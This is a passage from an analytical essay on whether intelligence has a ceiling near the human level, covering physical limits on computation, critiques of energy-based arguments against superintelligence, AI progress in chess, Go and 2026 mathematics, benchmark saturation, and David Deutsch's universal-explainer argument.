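Telescopes that can analyse the atmospheres of distant planets may provide evidence sooner. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on old Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis was one. If we found many oxygen-rich planets but no sign of intelligent aliens, that would strengthen the case for some later obstacle, which could be a ceiling on intelligence or something else. Finding a single alien probe would rule out a ceiling too low for interstellar travel, but we might not be able to tell whether its builders were much more intelligent than we are.

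## Which limits on brains also bind computers

The absence of aliens is weak evidence about how intelligent a machine could be. A more direct approach is to check whether each constraint on brains also applies to computers.

| Constraint | Human brain | Computer | Does it bind computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1.4 kg, inside a skull | Can fill many buildings | Only through cost and signal delays |
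| Energy | About 20 watts, from food | Up to 946 megawatts in one data centre | Yes, but at a far higher level |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre | Yes, but at a far higher level |
| Reliability of parts | Noise limits how thin axons can be | Errors are rare, and codes can correct most of them | Weakly |
| Lifespan | About 80 years | Chips wear out, but programs can move to new ones | No |
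| Inherited design | Evolution can only modify existing brains | Engineers can start again | Partly |
| Copying | Impossible | Takes minutes | No |
| Learning from scratch | Every child has to do it | Only the first copy has to do it | Once per model |

Signals take longer to cross a larger brain. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, more than a million times faster than signals in the fastest axon. In the 10 to 20 milliseconds a signal needs to cross a human brain, light in a fibre covers 2,000 to 4,000 km. A computer as wide as Western Europe could therefore pass signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

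The delay still matters because chips work much faster than neurons. A 3-gigahertz chip completes 15,000 cycles in the time light takes to travel through one kilometre of fibre. So large computers face the same trade-off as large brains, and engineers deal with it in a similar way, by grouping parts that need to communicate often.

Energy limits computers too, but they can use much more of it than brains can. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated in September that the largest AI data center in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computers. That would power 47 million human brains.

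Unreliable parts are a problem for both brains and computers. Electrons leak through the barriers in very small transistors, and ion channels that open at random cause false signals in thin axons. Computers can correct many of the resulting errors. If a machine keeps three copies of a bit and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote fails only about three times in a trillion. Brains can average over many noisy neurons, but they cannot check every signal.

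The largest practical difference may be that a trained AI model can be copied. A mathematician who has studied for 25 years can pass on what she learned only by teaching, and whatever she hasn't taught is lost when she dies. An AI model is a file, and a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second. The copy starts with everything the original had learned. But each copy needs its own chips, and a thousand copies share the same blind spots, so they may be less useful than a thousand different people of the same ability.

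Engineers can also abandon a bad design, which evolution can't. New chips still have to suit existing factories and software, and most language models begin by learning from human writing. But these constraints come from cost and habit, and a company with enough money could change them within years.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Computers do face limits that no redesign can remove. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

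$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Seth Lloyd, 2000) explains why. The laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so information that disappears from a computer must go somewhere, usually into the random motion of molecules. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, three inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. A NOT gate loses no information, because its output determines its input.

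At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A machine that used 20 watts, like a brain, could therefore erase at most

$$\frac{20}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, each a simple calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The limit is seven million times higher if each operation erases one bit, but an operation on a computer usually erases several. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten, which reduces the margin to a factor of 700,000.

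The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. One method is to count the signals that cross synapses and guess how many operations each represents. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed this and other methods for Open Philanthropy in 2020 and considered figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. The margin could then be anything from 7,000 to 70 million. It could be smaller still if molecules inside neurons do much of the computing, but Landauer's limit also applies to the brain. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts cannot erase more than about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

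Existing chips are far below the limit on energy efficiency. Forethought estimates that they perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, compared with a possible 3 × 10¹⁹. Nvidia rates its Rubin chip, announced in January 2026, at up to 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second. The chip draws roughly 2 kilowatts, so it performs up to about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The common estimate for a brain is 5 × 10¹³.

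Landauer's limit may not be final, because it applies only to operations that lose information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in steps that lose none. Such a reversible computer would recover most of the energy it used in each step. It would still need energy to remove errors, and reversible circuits tend to save energy only when they run slowly, so many writers consider them impractical.

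### Limits set by mass and size

Energy also limits how fast a computer can work, even if it wastes none. To calculate anything, a physical system has to change from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. Bremermann's limit, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, rests on this idea. Lloyd notes that other physicists accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, and relies instead on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin:

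$$\text{operations per second} \le \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

E is the average energy of the system and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied the formula to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more processors wouldn't raise the total, since each would run proportionally more slowly.

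Memory has a limit too. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, discusses a rule he proposed in 1981, which can be written for the number of bits I as

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, E is its total energy including its mass, and c is the speed of light. Bekenstein found the rule by imagining what would happen if someone lowered an object into a black hole. If the object held more information than this, the total entropy of the universe could fall, against the second law of thermodynamics. The rule covers complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak, which includes any ordinary computer.

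The bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere. Lloyd's estimate for the laptop is far lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he counted only the states that hot radiation in that volume could have.

Nobody could use such a laptop, whose memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin. Lloyd calculates that even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Each bit could also change about ten billion times in the time light took to cross the laptop, so distant parts would have to work almost independently.

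Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit, and the bits changed as fast as normal electrical forces allow, the machine could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Getting data in and out would be difficult, since reading 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits a second would take over 3,000 years. Even a machine a trillion times slower would do 10²⁸ operations a second, ten trillion times the common estimate for a brain.

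None of these figures measures intelligence, since a computer can waste any number of operations. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. If Lloyd's laptop had examined one position per operation since the Big Bang, it would have covered only about 10⁶⁸ of them. Yet people play Go well, and computers now beat the best of them, because both have learned which moves are worth considering. Better methods can therefore make a machine more intelligent without more computing power.

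### The cost of more intelligence

Several writers argue that practical limits will stop computers long before physics does. Michael Hippke (2021), in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, makes the case from the price of energy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, and the singularity is the runaway progress that might follow if such machines kept improving themselves. The argument has two main assumptions:

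1. Landauer's limit holds and reversible computing stays impractical, so 10²² operations will always cost about one euro.
2. Intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. Getting an answer in half the time takes more than twice the energy, and extra copies of a machine help less and less.

Hippke also expects improvements in algorithms to run out eventually. Training larger models could then become too expensive to be worthwhile. Hippke gives the first assumption a probability of 90% and the second about 80%. If they are independent, the probability that both hold is about 72%.

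The price in the first assumption does not follow from Landauer's limit. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a euro buys 36 million joules. At Landauer's limit, with ten erasures per operation, that would power about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred thousand times as many as Hippke allows. Hippke's price buys only about thirty times as many operations per euro as Forethought's figure for existing chips implies. One reader made the same objection and gave the price less than a 1% chance of being a lasting limit.

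The second assumption is more convincing. Part of it rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a task can get when N processors share the work:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

Here, s is the share of the task that has to happen in sequence. If s is 5%, a hundred processors make the task about 17 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster.

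This leaves open when the gains become too small to justify the extra power. Hippke imagines a machine with 200 points of intelligence that runs on one kilowatt and needs ten times the power to gain a few more points. Colossus 2 has almost a million times as much power, enough for nearly six tenfold steps, but the size of each step is invented. Hippke acknowledges that nobody knows whether intelligence could rise a thousandfold or would level off at an IQ of 210.

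The human brain is the best evidence that high intelligence need not be expensive. A reader pointed out that the brain of someone with an IQ of 200 uses only about 3 megawatt-hours by age 20. That is about right, since 20 watts for 20 years comes to 3.5 megawatt-hours. The reader priced this energy at no more than $30, which assumes electricity at about one cent per kilowatt-hour. At ten cents, it would be $350. The rest of the body needs energy too, and If Anyone Builds It's *But won’t we run out of data* gives about 100 watts for the whole person. Over 20 years, that is at most 17.5 megawatt-hours, or $1,750 at the same ten-cent rate.

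Hippke replied that this leaves out the resources evolution used. A child starts with about 700 megabytes of DNA that took millions of years to develop, and nobody knows how much of an adult's ability comes from it. The reader answered that writing 700 megabytes could take as little as about 6 trillionths of a joule, and that the resources evolution used don't affect how much energy intelligence physically requires. For that much data, Landauer's limit at room temperature is about 16 trillionths of a joule, which is still negligible.

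Both have a point. The brain shows that 3.5 megawatt-hours is enough once a good design exists, but finding the design could take far more energy. For a rough estimate, suppose that a million hominins were alive at any time during the three million years in which their brains tripled in size, and that each used 100 watts. Together they would have used about 9,500 exajoules, roughly what the world now uses in 15 years. This omits the hundreds of millions of years in which earlier animals evolved brains. But nearly all of that energy went into staying alive, and engineers can study the result without repeating the search. They also need to find a design only once.

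Another reader claimed that a computer could be ten thousand times less efficient than a brain and still cost less to run than the minimum wage in many countries. Such a computer would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so the claim is true only where electricity is very cheap. A computer a thousand times less efficient than a brain would cost $2 an hour at the same rate.

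### A trillion times America's electricity

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a much more pessimistic result. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need on present-day chips with what they call the Erasi equation:

$$E_{ASI} = E_{brain} \times f \times G \times s$$

- E_brain is the power use of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
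- f is how many times more efficient a brain is than a computer.
- G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match.
- s is how far it has to surpass them. Stiefel and Coggan use 3, because our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The machine would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts to surpass all 8 billion people, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing only one person would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times that capacity.

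Almost everything depends on f, which they calculate from a simulation of brain tissue by the Swiss Blue Brain Project:

1. Simulating 10 million neurons, including many of their molecules, took 270 kilowatts.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
3. The simulation ran about 30,000 times more slowly than real tissue, so matching a brain's speed would take 30,000 times more power.

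Stiefel and Coggan conclude that a brain is 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient as a computer, but they miscalculated one step. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2 × 10⁸, not the 9 × 10⁸ they report. Correcting this reduces all their results to a quarter, but a machine that surpasses one person would still need 200 times the power capacity of the United States. The choice of G affects the results more. An earlier version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, counted only 8 million people, and its main estimate was a hundred times lower even though it assumed a larger f.

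The main problem is that the energy needed to simulate a brain is a poor guide to the energy needed to be intelligent. The same method would make brains look hopelessly inefficient. Suppose a person simulated a chip with a billion logic gates by hand, working out one gate a second. A single cycle of the chip would take them 32 years and about 20 billion joules of brain energy. A chip that uses 100 watts and runs at 3 gigahertz spends about 30 billionths of a joule on the same cycle. By this reasoning, chips are more than 10¹⁷ times as efficient as brains, and brains are too inefficient to learn arithmetic, even though people do learn it.

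Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out an equally complex computation, however cleverly it is programmed. They offer little evidence for this. Much of what happens inside a neuron keeps the cell alive, and a machine could presumably leave that out. By Forethought's figure for existing chips, brains are only about five times as efficient as chips if 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, and 500 times as efficient if it takes 10¹⁷. Real programs seldom use a chip's full capacity, so the gap is larger in practice, but still far smaller than a factor of 10¹³.

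Stiefel and Coggan still believe that superintelligence is possible in principle, and suggest that machines built from organic molecules might achieve it.

### Whether chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher known for making large models run on less memory, made a stronger argument about hardware in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He starts from the fact that a computer has to move data as well as process it. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient, but numbers still have to travel from memory to the part of the chip that uses them. A larger memory is slower because much of it is further away. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip took several hundred times as much energy as adding it to another. Landauer's limit does not include the energy used to move data, so real computers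 may stop improving while they still use far more than the minimum energy.

Dettmers claims that graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Later gains came from one-time improvements. For example, chips now store many numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves three-quarters of the memory, but few bits are left to remove. Dettmers also thinks that steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply much of that growth, and without them spending would have to rise exponentially. Dettmers therefore expected building larger models to remain feasible for only one or two more years.

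The point about numerical precision is sound, and data movement is a real constraint. But in the history Dettmers describes, engineers repeatedly found another improvement when the last one ran out. Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on low-level programs for AI chips, replied in the company's *Research POV* (2025) that existing chips are largely idle and that designing software and hardware together could yield another tenfold gain. Together AI sells computing services, so it has an interest in this being true. In their January 2026 debate on FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers emphasised data movement and Fu emphasised unused capacity.

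Later figures do not fit the claim that hardware has stopped improving. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Newer chips also cost more, so this estimate doesn't settle the dispute about price, and such rapid growth cannot last long.

Dettmers adds that human intelligence has also hit a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough food to support a fetus with a larger brain. Even if this is correct, a limit on how much food a mother can absorb does not apply to computers.

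### How much room is left

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, tried to estimate the total remaining room for improvement. It measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware, so a program that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles the effective compute. The group called its work a rough research note.

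| Source of progress | Possible increase | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² times | Training can become far more efficient than human learning |
| Chip technology | 10² times | Chips keep their present basic design |
| Chip technology | 10⁶ times | Chips approach Landauer's limit |
| Chip production | 10⁵ times | Solar power on Earth supplies the energy |
| Chip production | 10¹⁴ times | Solar power in space captures the Sun's whole output |

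With chips near Landauer's limit, these multiply to 10²³ using energy collected on Earth, or 10³² using the whole Sun.

The software estimate is the least reliable. Forethought assumed that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations and that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹. If an operation is equally useful in both, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so there is at least that much room for improvement. Forethought then added a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn, and took the middle of the range. Nobody has measured any of these quantities well. The first step would also show more room for improvement if the training run were more wasteful.

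The hardware estimates have a firmer basis, though covering much of the Earth in solar panels would face obstacles other than physics. Two of the projected gains require neither a new kind of chip nor a new source of energy. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient. It also suggests that AI chips' share of the world's electricity, which was only 0.1% to 0.3% when it wrote, could rise a hundredfold. Together, these gains would allow about 20,000 times as much computation, even if software never improved again.

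## What AI systems have done at and beyond the human level

Physics allows computers far more room than brains, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a way to use it. The history of AI is a more direct test of whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. If it did, we would expect AI systems to improve more slowly as they approached the best humans, and then to level off at about their level. The longest record is in board games.

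### Chess and Go

AI Impacts (2020), a research project, measured how long computers took to cross the range of human ability in several tasks.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | Strong professional | About 20 years |
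| ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The times are only roughly comparable, because the starting and final levels differ. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, chess programs had entered the human range by 1957. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. A single match does not prove that Deep Blue was the better player overall, but later programs were clearly better than the best human players.

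Chess programs kept improving almost as fast after they reached the level of human champions. MacHack, a 1967 program, had a rating of about 1,500. Over the next thirty years, programs gained some 40 points a year and reached Kasparov's level, about 2,800. Over the two decades after that, they gained about 30 points a year and reached roughly 3,400.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates superhuman play in Go to 2017. That year Google DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

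Human players then improved too. Professional play had hardly improved for decades, but its quality began to rise about 18 months after AlphaGo, according to a study by Shin, Kim and Kim that the essayist Henrik Karlsson describes. At that point, the open-source program Leela Zero let players see which moves a strong engine was evaluating. The professionals had only lacked a better teacher, but someone who applied the plateau argument to Go in 2015 could have concluded that they were near the limit of human ability.

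### Why chess ratings level off

Howey takes the slowdown of chess engines at a rating "somewhere over 3,500" as a sign that machines in general will reach a limit, much as the best humans seem to stop at around 3,000. No human has reached 3,000. Magnus Carlsen set the record of 2882 in 2014. The rating system itself also makes ratings bunch together near perfect play, which is a bigger problem for Howey's argument.

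A chess rating predicts results against other players:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B. E is the average score that A should expect per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Solving for the difference in ratings gives

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{E}{1-E}$$

No player can be rated hundreds of points above an opponent that almost never loses. Suppose a perfect player beats a top engine in 2% of games and draws the rest. Its average score is 0.02 + 0.98/2 = 0.51, so its rating is only about 7 points higher than the engine's. If it won 10% of the games and drew the rest, the difference would be 35 points.

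Top chess engines now draw nearly all their games against one another from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers make them begin from lopsided positions to get fewer draws. We would expect frequent draws near a task ceiling, but they don't prove perfect play, because two engines with the same blind spots would also draw. In draughts, a program has certainly reached the ceiling. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and their program cannot lose.

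The best human chess players are still far from perfect play. By the Elo formula, an engine rated 3,500 should score about 97% against a player rated 2,882, though the comparison is rough because engines get their ratings by playing one another. A version of the program Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games while starting without one of its knights. Engine ratings may level off even if there is no limit to how intelligent a machine could be.

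### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a better test than chess because there are always harder problems to invent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

Research results were more modest at first. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have found any one of the results in a few months. If AI progress had stopped there, the results would have fitted quite well with a ceiling near the human level.

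AI progress in mathematics has sped up. In May 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof good enough for a top journal. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had "come close" to that standard, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included a disproof of a longstanding conjecture made by the mathematician Alain Connes.

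OpenAI began training another model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. The model proved that they can. Only one other of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, had been solved before. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.

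On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles with many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that telling puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that almost no expert expects a fast method to solve.

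This has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) relays the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper "horribly written", but said that its proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code". Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own amid rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

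AI next proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that, in its simplest form, limits how far the number of primes below n can stray from a standard estimate. An AI proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, limited the error to roughly n^(7/8), and the full hypothesis reduces it to roughly √n. For primes below 10²⁴, this lowers the maximum error from about 10²¹ to about 10¹². Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof of the weaker version.

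On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with the company's Claude models. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it is 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

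In August, 102 days before the proof, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and Claude raised the share of zeros proven to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier.

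Famous cases could mislead if AI systems had failed at nearly everything else, so djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four. The AI results were also not mainly lucky finds of a single exception to a rule. Such counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

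### Tests that run out

AI systems have reached perfect or near-perfect scores on standard tests just as quickly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

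Scores on such tests have to level off, because nobody can score more than 100%. Suppose the odds of solving a typical Tier 4 problem rose by the same percentage every month. For the score to go from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, the odds would have to rise by about 60% a month. At that rate, a model's score would climb from 50% to 90% in under five months, but from 90% to only 99% in the next five. A graph of the scores would seem to show progress stopping, even though the models were improving as fast as before.

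The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem by merging many tests into one scale. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test together with the ability of each model, so harder tests can extend the scale when models reach the top scores on the old ones. The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. These figures show no sign of a slowdown, although the index, like IQ, has no natural unit.

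*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models and experts chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent carried out the work for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, the models matched the best human attempts about three and a half months before reaching 2.3 times their efficiency, and did not slow down afterwards. Eight tasks are a small sample, though, and the world's best researchers may not have been among the 24 experts.

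Unsolved problems also make a test without a maximum score, and Epoch AI has built a new benchmark from them. Some solutions matter far more than others, so mathematicians sort the problems by significance, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. But good open problems may become scarce. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that AI is mining them "in a non-renewable fashion". If Tao is right, the number of famous problems solved each year will eventually fall, however capable the models become.

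### Where people are still ahead

AI systems are still worse than people at some tasks. On the standard setup of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. AI systems can also have strange weaknesses in tasks where they are usually superhuman. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program with a trick that another program had discovered. He slowly surrounded a group of his opponent's stones, and the top program failed to detect the danger.

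AI proofs are often hard to learn from. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran past 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Good mathematicians are expected to explain why a theorem is true, and AI models are still far behind them at this.

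As late as August 2026, Schneier and Rafi wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Given the results of the next three months, this claim can't be defended for solving well-defined problems, though it may still be true of explaining results or deciding which questions are worth asking. In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt suggested that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time.

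OpenAI's model also failed far more often than it succeeded. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. Of those results, 63% were full solutions, so it fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it attempted. But nobody else had solved any of the problems, so the failures don't show that the model was below the human level.

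### Learning from human work

Perhaps AI models cannot become much more capable than us because they learn from what people have written. If a model only imitated mathematicians, we would have no reason to expect better proofs from it than from them.

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the games of chess players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at a level of about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so the move that most of them would choose is often better than any one player's choice. This method can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. To do that, a model needs feedback that doesn't depend on human opinion. AlphaGo Zero got it from winning and losing games, and a model that does mathematics can get it from a proof checker such as Lean.

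The models still rely heavily on human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He still calls the solutions "deeply creative", and notes that mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. If AI could only recombine existing ideas, its progress might slow once it had tried the most promising combinations. The unfamiliar code in the Unique Games proof is some evidence that AI can do more than recombine.

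### Speed, numbers and quality

A computer could also outperform people by thinking faster or running in thousands of copies, without having a better thought than a person could. Speed and copying may explain some of the results, but probably not most of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

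Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person would need 50 to 1,000 hours to read that much text at an ordinary pace. Mathematicians have spent far longer than 1,000 hours on many famous problems, so the model does not seem to have succeeded simply by doing more thinking than people had. It also had the advantage of knowing far more of the mathematical literature than any one person. That knowledge adds to its intelligence under Legg and Hutter's definition, which is based only on how well an agent achieves its goals.

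The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better example of quantity. Its 17.4 million lines of Lean would take someone writing 100 lines a day 476 years. A person also helped find the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. We can't tell from this how far Claude would have got alone.

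### The ceilings that remain possible

Machines have passed the best humans at chess, Go and solving precisely stated problems in mathematics. The plateau argument assumes that whatever limits human brains also limits every other kind of mind, which is false for these tasks. Any ceiling at the human level would therefore have to apply only to other kinds of thinking.

A ceiling is most plausible in work where nobody can quickly check the answer, such as running a country or judging which scientific theory deserves twenty years of research. In such work, models have little to learn from except human opinion and slow, ambiguous results. They may therefore stay near the human level for longer, but the cause would be a lack of feedback, which better ways of measuring success could provide.

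A ceiling somewhat above the human level is harder to rule out. AI systems could keep improving at their present pace for another year and then level off, with no sign of it in their progress so far. A slowdown would be good evidence of such a ceiling if it appeared on measures with no maximum score and in several laboratories at once, while they were still adding computing power and trying new methods.

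## Whether more intelligence stops being useful

A mind far more intelligent than ours might be possible but gain little from the extra intelligence. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child. If most of the problems that matter were like this, or depended mostly on something other than thinking, the height of the physical ceiling would make little practical difference.

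### Whether humans can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that no other mind could understand anything that humans cannot. The forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and he expands on it in a podcast interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*:

1. The brain is a universal computer. With enough time and memory, it could run any program that any other computer can run.
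2. People can add speed and memory, at first with pencil and paper, then with computers and perhaps one day with implants.
3. If something stayed beyond us even with this help, part of the world would be inexplicable. Deutsch thinks that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

Therefore aliens and machines can differ from us only in speed and memory.

Deutsch was answering Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The third step is doubtful, because an explanation could be too large for a human mind without being supernatural.

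Deutsch himself includes the condition of enough time and memory, for instance in an essay for the Oxford Martin School, and that condition greatly weakens the conclusion. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need 24 years, and would forget the beginning long before reaching the end. Similarly, one participant in the thread argues that a child in kindergarten could learn each step of the logic behind a computer chip without knowing what the steps were for.

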